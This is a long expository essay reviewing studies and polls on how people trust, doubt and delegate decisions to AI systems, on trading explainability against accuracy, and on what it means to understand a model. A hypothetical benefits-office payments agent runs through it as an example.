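Participants also overestimated how often the models answered the exam questions correctly. This result needs more caution because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. A participant used to chatbots doing well on easier questions would look overconfident in the models in this experiment. The effect of length doesn't have this problem, because the researchers balanced the styles of explanation across the questions.

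People responded sensibly to expressions of doubt. Their estimates were more accurate when the wording happened to match the model's own confidence. But the researchers found this by reanalyzing answers they had already collected, and participants' own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate in these cases.

Few of these participants knew much about the exam subjects, so experts might do better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams alongside AI agents. Coherent reasoning and a grasp of the question predicted whether an agent's answer was correct, but the players based their trust on other features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations.

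### Guessing from one task to another

People also judge a system by what it has already got right. A new colleague who is good at calculus can probably add up. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines whether such assumptions work for language models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles.

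For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They were more likely to change it after a wrong answer than after a right one.

The paper gives an example of how this can make a better model worse in practice. Two models can both do arithmetic perfectly. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Suppose a user tries the better model, decides it is good at mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of all three types of problem. A third of its answers will be wrong, whereas she would get no wrong answers from the weaker model if she used it only for arithmetic.

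To see how real models compared with people's expectations, the researchers trained a small language model to predict people's estimates, and then checked those predictions against the answers of eight larger models. The basic score for each question was:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's estimate of the probability that the answer is right, and α sets how much wrong answers count. An α of 1 represents a user who relies on the model whenever she thinks it is more likely to be right than wrong, and an α of 99 represents one who relies on it only when she is at least 99% sure. The researchers then scaled the results to lie between 0 and 1.

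For the less cautious user, GPT-4 matched expectations best (0.569) and the small model Alpaca did worst (0.466). For the very cautious user, Alpaca came first (0.392) and GPT-4 came last (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. But the gap for the very cautious user is only 0.013, so the result is better evidence that GPT-4's advantage disappears than that GPT-4 is worse.

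Llama-2 solved an economics problem but got a basic sum wrong, and it kept track of footballers swapping positions in one question but not in a nearly identical one. These models are now old, and people may have a better idea of what to expect from newer ones. But an official who sees the payments agent interpret a complicated tax record could still wrongly assume that it can also count paydays.

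*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites a finding by Dreyfuss and Raux that people project human ideas of difficulty onto language models. If so, a failure on an easy task should damage people's confidence more than a failure on a hard one. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The attempts included one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for chances to use the tool themselves, and could win $0.50 each time it drew the right diagram from their description.

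People who had seen errors on simple diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who had seen errors on complex diagrams bid $0.25, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a questionnaire, however, the errors on simple diagrams lowered people's expectations of AI more. Anthis and colleagues suggest that both patterns of error were easy to notice, so participants could predict the tool's failures even when it failed on simple diagrams. The errors of real systems rarely follow such clear patterns.

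### Seeing a system make mistakes

People may also hold a mistake against a machine more than they would against a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested this in five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In one study, 361 people acted as admissions officers for a business school and forecast how well real students had done. Some first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model and how each turned out, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus, which paid $1 for each forecast, out of ten, that was close enough to the truth.

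The model outperformed the human forecasters in every study, but people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the human. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion, and argued that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake. Participants saw 15 forecasts, so the experiment doesn't show that one mistake is enough to cause this loss of confidence.

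Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's or woman's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Some heard that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

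weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

When people guessed someone's weight and then received advice, they moved on average 45% of the way toward the advice if it came from an algorithm and 30% if it came from earlier participants. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would therefore go up by 9 pounds on average for an algorithm, but by only 6 for other people. The true weight was 164 pounds. People also preferred algorithmic advice when they forecast which songs would be popular and who would find whom attractive. When Logg and colleagues asked researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

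The two sets of results are compatible, because the people guessing weights hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in Dietvorst's control groups hadn't either, and they chose the algorithm more often than the human. The preference for algorithms was weaker when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

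Later work doesn't support a general rule in either direction. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people were about equally divided between preferring a human and preferring an algorithm across a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others ignored the information.

The diagram experiment confirms that people rely less on generative AI after they see more errors. Average bids were $0.27 after one error in ten, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If participants had expected the tool to do as well for them as it had in the demonstration, a chance to use it would have been worth:

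- 0.9 × $0.50 = $0.45 after one error
- 0.5 × $0.50 = $0.25 after five errors

The value fell by 20 cents, but the bids fell by only 6 cents. People may have bid low because they doubted their own descriptions or disliked gambling, so the bids weren't necessarily mistaken. But they aren't evidence that people overreacted to the extra errors. Anthis and colleagues didn't include a human who made the same mistakes, so their experiment can't show whether people would have been more forgiving of a human.

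On some questions in the trivia tournament, an AI teammate could answer without asking anyone, and a wrong answer could cost its team points. Teams could prevent this by muting the AI. One AI answered a question about Christ with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence, and its team immediately asked to mute it. Dietvorst and colleagues would have expected this reaction, but it wasn't typical. Compared with the best possible timing, 73% of muting decisions came too late and 18% too early, with the early ones off by about 10 questions in a round of 20. Some lateness was unavoidable, because the best timing depended on knowing in advance which questions the AI would get wrong. Muting still helped eight of the nine teams.

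### Feeling that one understands

People who say they understand a doctor but not an algorithm may be wrong about the doctor. Cadario and colleagues (2021) found that people thought they understood a doctor's reasoning better than an algorithm's until asked to explain both. Most patients can imagine looking at a mole and worrying about it, but that doesn't tell them how a doctor distinguishes a harmless mole from a cancer.

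This weakens a common objection to the payments agent, that nobody can say why it refused the cleaner. People who make this objection might find it just as hard to say how an official weighs up a doubtful claim. An official does have other advantages, because the cleaner can argue with her and people have long experience of the mistakes officials make.

An AI's fluency can also give people a feeling of understanding. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, suggests that people who read a confident, detailed explanation can find it hard to tell whether they have understood it or only read it. The closest evidence in his review comes from Fernandes and colleagues, who gave people logical reasoning problems in two studies, with 246 and 452 participants. In the first study, people helped by a language model scored about 3 points above the usual standard but overestimated their scores by about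 4 points. The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves the most, but with AI help this pattern faded or disappeared. The researchers asked participants about their own scores, not about the model, so the studies support Koch's suggestion only indirectly.

### Mistaken reasons for trust and for doubt

A mistaken belief about how a system works can make it seem better understood than it is. In the Searchlight survey, 33% of people thought AI learns to write because programmers wrote down rules for it. Someone who believes this could reasonably conclude that the payments agent's makers understand it, because one of them must have written the rule that made it refuse the cleaner. No one wrote such a rule, but because she believes someone did, she may be happy to let the agent decide more claims as long as its makers are honest.

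People can draw wrong conclusions from accurate knowledge of how an AI system works. Someone who learns that a language model guesses the next word may wrongly conclude that it can't be reliable at anything. Guesses can be right nearly all the time, and an organization using the model can count how often they are. A ridiculous answer is also a poor reason to reject a system that makes fewer mistakes than the people who would otherwise do the work.

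Koch cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely on AI too little. The trivia teams relied on AI both too little and too much. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct AI suggestion and were misled by a wrong one in 1.7% of cases. When one of their two AI teammates agreed with their own wrong answer, they failed to take up the correct suggestion 64.5% of the time.

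Two people can both say that AI isn't well enough understood to decide benefit claims, but for different reasons. One may think that the system looks up answers in a database nobody has checked, while the other may know that its developers can't trace why it refuses a claim. A thorough check of the database might satisfy the first person but wouldn't address the second person's objection. Their answers would look the same in a poll whose only question was whether AI is well enough understood.

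## Which decisions people would hand over, and on what conditions

Hardly anyone accepts all AI decisions or rejects them all. A benefits claimant may be happy for an AI agent to book her appointment but object to it deciding her claim, even though she understands the agent equally badly in both cases. Pollsters have asked people which tasks they would hand over, and experimenters have varied the details of a task to find out which ones affect people's willingness to hand it over.

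### What makes a decision consequential in people's eyes

CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) reports on a March survey of 2,500 US adults by CBS and the polling firm YouGov. Americans were comfortable with AI proofreading and searching online, but less comfortable with it making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes, handling their finances or driving their taxis. Young and old answered similarly.

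CBS News suggests that people will hand over tasks that are impersonal or even boring, and tasks that affect them less directly. Boredom doesn't explain much, though, because tax returns are boring too and people hold those back. The tasks people hold back differ in several ways at once from those they would hand over, such as proofreading. The table separates these differences, using decisions at the benefits office as examples.

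| Feature | Decision with little of it | Decision with a lot of it |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Asking a claimant for a missing payslip | Stopping a household's rent payments |
| Irreversibility | Holding a payment for a day | Refusing emergency housing on a freezing night |
| Moral content | Adding up a month's wages | Deciding whether a family's hardship justifies an exception |
| Scarcity | Paying everyone who qualifies | Choosing which ten of fifty families get a flat |
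| Effect on oneself | Deciding a stranger's claim | Deciding one's own claim |

Polls rarely isolate any of these, because real decisions tend to combine them. In its February survey, Pew Research Center (2026) also asked US adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. Only 7% would be extremely or very comfortable, while 71% would be not too or not at all comfortable. The risk falls on the passenger, and a crash is serious and cannot be undone. Unfamiliarity may also play a part, since 93% never ride in such cars.

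Comparing similar questions within one poll is a little more informative. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes two military questions from the university's March poll. It reports that 36% favoured using AI to select targets and 51% opposed it, while 45% favoured using it for surveillance and 44% opposed it. The obvious difference is that selecting a target can lead directly to someone's death, so it is surprising that support was only nine points lower.

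In the same poll, 80% of Americans were unwilling to take a job in which their direct supervisor was an AI program that assigned their tasks and schedules. A bad schedule rarely does serious harm, and the employer can fix it the next week, so high stakes and irreversibility don't fully explain people's reluctance. People may dislike taking orders from a machine or expect the effects of many small decisions to add up.

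In health care, more people want to be told about the use of AI when the task is more important. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 1,737 US adults whether a healthcare provider should tell them about particular uses of AI. The share who said yes was 56% for scheduling appointments, 64% for ordering prescription refills, 72% for taking notes, and 81% for both analyzing scans and making diagnoses. More than half want to know even about scheduling, where the most likely harm is a wrong appointment time. A clinic could meet this demand without understanding its system at all, because people are asking only to be told when AI is used.

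### Moral decisions

Weizenbaum thought computers should not make some decisions, however well they made them, and many people seem to agree. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray report nine studies of moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants were averse to machines making these decisions even when the outcomes were good. Their aversion was linked to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel.

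Bigman and Gray also tested three ways to make the machine more acceptable: limiting it to giving advice, making it seem more able to feel, and making it seem more expert. Some of these helped, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

Polls about weapons show the same pattern, although their wording needs careful reading. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Of 2,200 US adults, 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI. Few people are likely to oppose something described that way. On whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, 57% disagreed and 29% agreed. The numbers who agreed with each statement add up to 2,293, more than the number of respondents, so at least 93 people endorsed both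 human judgment and weapons that decide alone. Some of them probably tend to agree with any statement in a poll.

People may also prefer human decision-makers because they expect them to do a better job. Bansak and Paulson, in *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, asked about 9,000 Americans to choose from pairs of decision-makers who decided either which defendants to release before trial or which applicants should get a bank loan. Each description included whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, the rate of crimes or unpaid loans that followed its decisions, and how often it wrongly judged white and minority people to be a risk.

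When humans and algorithms performed equally well, people preferred humans on average. This preference came largely from people who believed that humans do better in the real world. A group of roughly the same size believed the opposite and preferred algorithms almost as strongly. People held humans and algorithms to much the same standards, and fairness between racial groups was not a high priority for either.

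If people reject the payments agent because they expect it to make mistakes, the office can try to win them over with evidence of its accuracy, but that evidence won't persuade people who share Weizenbaum's objection. Bansak and Paulson's results favour the view that people object because they expect mistakes, but not decisively. Even when shown performance figures, their respondents leaned towards whichever type of decision-maker they already thought was better. They may have doubted the figures, or they may have formed their beliefs to match an existing preference. Unpaid loans are also easy to count, whereas many moral decisions have no comparable measure of performance.

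### A human as well as the machine

Most people choose a combination of human and machine when pollsters offer it. Quinnipiac asked people whom they would rely on if an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Of those asked, 81% chose both together, 14% a human alone, and 3% the AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said this reflected a lack of trust in AI.

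But people who choose both aren't necessarily giving up any accuracy. Suppose the AI misses 5 cancers in 100, a doctor misses 10 in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the patient has further tests whenever either of them sees something, the share of cancers that both miss is:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

Together, the doctor and the AI would miss one cancer in 200, compared with one in 20 for the AI alone. But they would also raise more false alarms, and in practice they may well struggle with the same scans, which would make them miss more cancers than that. They could even do worse than the AI alone if the doctor has the last word and often overrules the AI when it is right. The poll didn't specify any of this, so only the 14% who wanted a human alone clearly chose the less accurate option.

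Americans have become less open to AI in their care, even though the technology has improved. In a national poll commissioned by Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), 42% of 1,007 adults were open to it, down from 52% in 2024. Yet 20% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had used AI tools for medical advice, which is easier to ignore than a hospital's decision.

### Rating explanations and giving them up

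A short list of rules is easy to follow, but it may miss patterns that a more complicated model would pick up, so an office that wants explanations may have to accept more mistakes. Simple models are sometimes just as accurate, but when they aren't, somebody has to choose between accuracy and ease of explanation.

In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies, with 2,475 participants in the United States and Britain, on how the public weighs an AI's explainability against its accuracy. They called an AI explainable if people could explain its decisions in non-technical terms, which is closer to interpretability than to the reasons given in a refusal letter.

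In one study, 170 Americans each read about 20 uses of AI. They rated how important it was that the AI be explainable, even if it performed accurately, from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organizing pictures. Half the participants read about an AI that made decisions and half about one that only made recommendations. The median was 4 in both groups, and the difference between their ratings could easily have been due to chance. People apparently want an explanation as much when an AI recommends as when it decides, which would make sense if the official reviewing its drafts has only 72 seconds for each.

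The researchers repeated this with 258 Americans and 246 Britons, matching each sample to its country's population on age, gender and race, and replaced "explainable" with "understandable". The average ratings were 3.70 in the US and 3.68 in Britain. In both countries, people rated understanding about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and about 0.6 points higher when the AI shared out something scarce.

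Real decisions about scarce goods nearly always have high stakes too, so these results couldn't separate the two effects. The next study separated them by having 84 participants read four versions of each of five decisions, with stakes that were high or low and goods that were scarce or plentiful. In one of the decisions, an AI chose who would get a flu vaccine. High stakes raised the importance of explainability by 0.85 points and scarcity raised it by 0.49, and neither effect depended on the other. People seem to want an explanation partly to check that the goods are being divided fairly.

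Nussberger and colleagues give the example of a scheme for distributing Covid-19 vaccines that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that somebody had written by hand, so they had a good explanation available despite claiming otherwise.

Accuracy didn't remove the desire for an explanation either. Another 261 Americans rated how much explainability mattered for separate AI models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. It mattered slightly less for the more accurate models, but the average rating was at least 3.72 at every level.

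Only the last two studies made participants trade explainability against accuracy. Participants moved a slider between a completely accurate AI that was not at all explainable and a completely explainable AI that was not at all accurate. With the midpoint scored as 0 and a preference for accuracy as negative, the average was −0.36 among 112 participants and −0.32 in a representative sample of 1,344. On average, people who had consistently rated explainability as important gave up some of it for accuracy.

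However, the −0.32 indicates a lean that is far from a consensus. The reported statistics imply that the standard deviation of the answers, a measure of how widely they varied, was about four times that distance from the midpoint.

In the representative sample, high stakes shifted people's preferences towards accuracy by a further 0.28 points, and scarcity by 0.15. These effects are tiny, at 0.06 and 0.03 standard deviations, when researchers usually call 0.2 small. They were larger among the 112 participants who could compare all the versions. In a further experiment that didn't mention how far stakes and scarcity could vary, the effect of scarcity could have been due to chance. The study is good evidence that people favour accuracy, but only very weak evidence that higher stakes make this preference much stronger.

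It may seem contradictory that high stakes make people value explanations more and also make them readier to sacrifice them. It isn't, because high stakes can make accuracy more important as well. Suppose someone values a system as follows:

value = a × accuracy + e × explainability

With low stakes, her weights might be a = 4 and e = 3. With high stakes, they might be a = 8 and e = 5. Explainability matters more to her when the stakes are high, but its weight falls from 75% of the weight on accuracy to about 63%.

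The slider favoured accuracy, because a vaccine program that is "not at all accurate" is useless however clearly its decisions are explained, while an accurate program that offers no explanation is merely uncomfortable. The researchers concede that their definition of accuracy, which stressed making fewer mistakes, may also have made it more appealing. Participants also had to take the accuracy for granted, but in real life people often want an explanation because they aren't sure that the decision is right.

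Nussberger and colleagues find the result worrying. They borrow the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt" for getting answers without understanding why they work. If nobody knows how a drug works, for example, a doctor who prescribes it has trouble foreseeing how it will interact with another drug. The people in these studies were most willing to give up understanding where the damage could be greatest. A defender of their choice could reply that a less accurate system also does the most damage in those cases, and does it immediately.

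### Two citizens' juries

Moving a slider takes seconds, and people may choose differently after more thought. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, that each spent five days on the question in February 2019. A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear evidence about a policy question, discuss it and vote. The organizers selected 18 people for each jury to resemble the English population, and paid them £500 each. Some expert witnesses argued for a position, and others gave a neutral account.

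The jurors considered four uses of AI, with a choice of three systems for each:

- An expert system, which follows rules, was less accurate than human experts, but people could trace its reasoning from start to end.
- A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was as accurate as human experts. People could tell which factors were important but not how they mattered.
- A deep learning system was more accurate than human experts and gave no explanation.

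| Use of AI | Chose the expert system | Chose the random forest | Chose deep learning | Thought an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0% | 14% | 86% | 28% |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 3% | 6% | 92% | 36% |
| Recruitment | 19% | 56% | 25% | 67% |
| Criminal justice | 42% | 36% | 22% | 72% |

One juror is nearly 3% of the total, so small differences mean little. The recruitment result is particularly uncertain because six Manchester jurors voted for each system, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry voted for the random forest. But the difference between health care and criminal justice is too large for a few votes to explain.

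Jurors' comments suggest that this contrast had more to do with whether people could use the explanation than with how high the stakes were. A wrong prediction that somebody will commit another crime can do great harm, yet only 22% of jurors wanted the most accurate system to make it. A rejected applicant who learns what she lacked can do better next time, and an offender can work on whatever counted against him. Jurors heard that stroke patients, however, don't usually ask how the doctor reached the diagnosis.

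Jurors also doubted that accuracy meant as much outside medicine. They didn't think there was necessarily one best candidate for a job. They worried that the data behind hiring and criminal justice systems was subjective or biased, and thought an explainable system would help people notice this. Some replied that human decisions in these areas are often biased too, and that AI might correct them.

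The cleaner's claim looks much more like a job application than a stroke. If the refusal letter mentions that two paydays fell in one month, she can send in her payslips and have the income counted properly. A more accurate agent would wrongly refuse fewer people, but that doesn't help her if she is still wrongly refused and can't find out why.

One juror compared a patient matched with a kidney to a lottery winner, who needs to know that she won but not the order in which the balls were drawn. The comparison doesn't fit a patient who is repeatedly passed over, who may want to know why. Nussberger and colleagues found that people value explanations more when resources are scarce, as kidneys are. The kidney vote was surprisingly the most lopsided of the four, perhaps because the jurors imagined themselves receiving the kidney.

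Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of witnesses may have affected the comparison between health and the other areas. In the health sessions, jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and from a support worker at the Stroke Association. In the recruitment and criminal justice sessions, they heard from people who would use the systems, but not from rejected applicants or offenders.

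Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a rule entitling everyone to an explanation in all circumstances may not suit citizens' preferences or best interests, and that policy should differ between fields. McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, reads the juries' findings as ambivalent and argues that other measures and other forms of explanation could have led to different conclusions. The votes do show some ambivalence. For kidney matching, 36% of jurors thought an explanation at least fairly important, but only 8% voted for a system that offered any. Jurors still expected a doctor to tell patients about the decision and answer their questions.

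A larger experiment found a much smaller difference between medicine and other fields. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (2025), Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people to choose a system on behalf of an organization. The options were 75% accurate with full transparency, 85% accurate with partial transparency, and 95% accurate with none. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 1.88 times as high for diagnosing eye disease as for hiring or credit scoring, and 1.67 times as high as for criminal justice.

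Their statistical model implies that if people saw error rates and didn't have to justify their choice, about 41% would choose the most accurate system in medicine and 27% in hiring, far below the juries' 86% and 92%. The field of use, the wording and whether people had to justify their choice together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices. Saying "95% accurate" instead of "5% errors" made people trust their chosen system more, but didn't detectably change which one they chose.

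### The Danish experiment

A Danish experiment seems to contradict the juries. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, had 1,027 adults imagine that a hospital would use AI to diagnose them or suggest a treatment. In each of 12 rounds, they chose between three systems that differed in six features, or rejected all three. The researchers then worked out how much each feature contributed to people's choices:

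- 46.8% for whether the physician or the system was responsible for the decision
- 27.3% for how explainable the decision was
- 14.8% for whether anyone had tested the system for discrimination
- 6.6% for how well the system performed
- 3.0% for whether it diagnosed illness or planned treatment
- 1.5% for whether the hospital would use it for very severe diseases

On these figures, explanation counted for about four times as much as performance. But all the systems were at least as good as a physician, so the 6.6% measures only how much people cared about the difference between "equally good" and "significantly better". It doesn't show that they would accept a system worse than a physician. Ploug and colleagues say that performance would probably have counted for more if some systems had been worse.

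The researchers also estimated a score for each version of a feature. These scores add up, so they can show how the Danes would have ranked systems like those the jurors saw:

| Performance compared with a physician | Explanation | Danish score | Closest option for the juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | None | 0.267 − 0.836 = −0.569 | Deep learning |
| Equally good | Less than a physician's | −0.319 − 0.270 = −0.589 | Random forest |
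| Equally good | As good as a physician's | −0.319 + 1.106 = 0.787 | None |
| Worse | Full | Not tested | Expert system |

The Danes' favourite among these was a system that performed as well as physicians and explained its decisions equally well. The jurors never had that option, because their fully explainable system performed worse than human experts. Both studies offered a choice between a system that outperformed experts but gave no explanation and one that matched experts and gave some, and the Danes were almost exactly indifferent between the two. They therefore disagreed with the jurors much less than the headline percentages suggest.

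The two studies still disagree somewhat, since the jurors were far from indifferent. The Danes completed a short survey, while the jurors had days of evidence about lives that accuracy could save. The Danes also read that AI can make errors, treat patients unjustly and be hard to explain. Their options described performance in words, and "significantly better" may have sounded less impressive than it should. A partial explanation also meant something different in each study. Nobody has varied these details one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

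Responsibility mattered more to the Danes than anything else. With a physician responsible, an unexplained system that was only as good as a physician scored:

−0.319 − 0.836 + 1.900 = 0.745

A significantly better and fully explained system that was itself responsible scored:

0.267 + 1.106 − 1.900 = −0.527

People would rather have a doctor take responsibility for an AI system that nobody can explain than have an excellent, well-explained system for which no doctor is responsible. Similarly, 81% of Americans want a human and an AI to read their scans together, and the jurors expected doctors to deliver the news. These findings don't settle what a doctor must do to be responsible. She could examine every case, or the hospital could take the cheaper option of putting her name on decisions that she has no time to check. The Danish respondents probably had the first arrangement in mind.

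### What users let a coding agent do

All these people answered questions about imaginary systems. Programmers who use AI agents make a similar choice every day, and their computers record it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, examined how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands. Users can approve each action or let the agent proceed without asking.

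New users used automatic approval for all the agent's actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to watch for problems as the agent works rather than check each step in advance.

These users gave the model more freedom after seeing what it did with their own code, without needing an explanation of how it works. That doesn't prove their trust was well placed, because people who had bad experiences may have quit long before their 750th session, and constantly clicking "approve" is tedious even for someone who has doubts. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it has an interest in the result.

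Programming is unusually easy to delegate. A programmer can test the agent's work within minutes and, if it fails, can usually restore the old version of a file. She also chose the agent, benefits from the time it saves and can stop it when she likes. The cleaner, whose claim the office chose to delegate, has none of these advantages.

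## What it means to understand an AI system, and how far anyone does

A programmer who has watched a coding agent work for 750 sessions may feel that she understands it, while a researcher who studies the inside of the same model may tell her that nobody does. They can both be right, because she can know roughly what the agent will do with her files even though the researcher can't follow the calculation that makes it do so.

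### Opaque to whom, and in what respect

In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations in science, defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know all the elements of it that are relevant to what she wants to know. She may be able to learn the rest with more study. He called a process essentially opaque to her if, given the kind of creature she is, she could never know all the relevant elements.

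A language model with ten billion parameters does roughly ten billion multiplications for each word it writes. A person doing one per second without a break would need about 317 years to work out a single word. No one will ever be able to follow the payments agent step by step, so at that level it is opaque to everyone. But Humphreys' definition covers only the relevant elements, and an official doesn't need to follow every multiplication to know why the agent refused the cleaner, just as a forecaster can explain a storm without tracking each molecule of air. Nobody knows whether every decision can be explained in this shorter way.

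Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the procedure the program follows as a whole. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that procedure. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, on a real machine with real data. An official could know that the old benefits program refuses people with incomes above 1,400, and which lines of code add up the wages, without knowing that a damaged file made it count one wage twice when it handled a particular claim. The office could record every number in the agent's run when it refused the cleaner and still not know what procedure the agent followed.

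The computer scientist Zachary Lipton complained in 2016 that researchers called their models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, summarize his two broad meanings. One concerns how a model works, and the other concerns reasons that somebody can give for an output afterwards, which may reveal little about how the model works. Lipton also asked whether a person could go through a model's whole calculation in a reasonable time. A person could do this with a list of five rules but not with 50,000, so a simple type of model can still be too large to understand.

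### Five kinds of understanding

The office wants to know both how the agent works and what it will do. The table lists five kinds of understanding, roughly from easiest to hardest to achieve for a language model.

| Kind of understanding | What the office might know about the payments agent | How far people had it by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How often it succeeds | It gets about 97.5% of claims right | Routine, though the tests can mislead |
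| Where it will fail | It does badly on claims from people with several employers | Partial, and mostly by trial and error |
| Why it made one decision | It refused the cleaner because it counted two paydays in one month | Sometimes, in simple cases |
| How it works inside | Which internal steps turn pay dates into a month's income | Fragments |
| What it is certain to do, or never to do | It will never refuse anyone whose income is under the limit | Nothing this general for a large language model |

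People don't have to gain these kinds of understanding in order. For example, researchers have traced how one model works out the capital of Texas, but they can't list all the questions it will get wrong.

### How often it succeeds

Developers measure a model's accuracy on examples that they kept out of its training. Grote and Buchholz give the usual definition, which is the average loss, where the loss measures how far each output is from the truth:

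average loss = (loss on claim 1 + loss on claim 2 + … + loss on claim n) / n

If a wrong decision counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the average loss is the error rate. Suppose the agent gets 245 of the office's 10,000 old claims wrong. Its error rate is 2.45%, and the usual margin of error is only about 0.3 percentage points either way. That margin accounts for chance in which claims were chosen, but not for the possibility that next year's claimants will differ from last year's.

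A score can also overstate a model's ability because the test questions were in its training data. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit showing that leading models had been trained on some of the test's problems. Outsiders can rarely check for this. Wan, Klyman and colleagues examined 13 AI companies for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) and found that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

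The benefits office can avoid the problem by testing the agent on confidential claims that no developer has seen. This would give it a reliable estimate of how well the agent handles the average claim, though people disagree about whether any such estimate justifies letting the agent decide.

### Where it will fail

The experiments by Vafa and colleagues suggest that an AI's success at one task can be a poor guide to its success at another. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, describes models that outperform human baselines on PhD-level science questions, while a top model reads analog clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time. Once someone has found a weakness like this, people can avoid using the model for that task, but it is hard to know beforehand which tasks to test.

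The office cannot test every possible claim. If a claim has 20 features that are either present or absent, such as a second employer or a missing payslip, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. The office's 10,000 test claims cover fewer than 1% of them. Most of the rest are probably rare, or equivalent in practice to combinations the office has tested, but the office can't tell which are equivalent without knowing what affects the agent's decisions.

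Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) explains that technicians have trouble reproducing faults to analyze them, because outputs may change with the wording of a request, its context or the earlier conversation. It also reports that the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and malfunctions, listed 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. That rise is poor evidence that systems have become less predictable, because many more people were using them and reporting what went wrong.

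The model's confidence is somewhat useful, as the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues showed. The office could send an official the claims on which the agent has low confidence. This would catch many mistakes but miss those the agent makes with high confidence, which may include the cleaner's refusal.

### Why it made one decision

The simplest way to investigate the cleaner's refusal is to change her file and run the agent again. An official could move the second payday into the next month and change nothing else. Because the agent's output may vary from run to run, the official would need to run it many times on each version. If the agent refused the original file in 48 runs out of 50 and the changed file in 3 out of 50, the payday clearly made a difference.

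The cleaner still wouldn't know why the agent did so. It may have added up her wages wrongly, or it may treat irregular pay as a sign of fraud. She would answer the first mistake with her payslips and the second with a letter from her employer.

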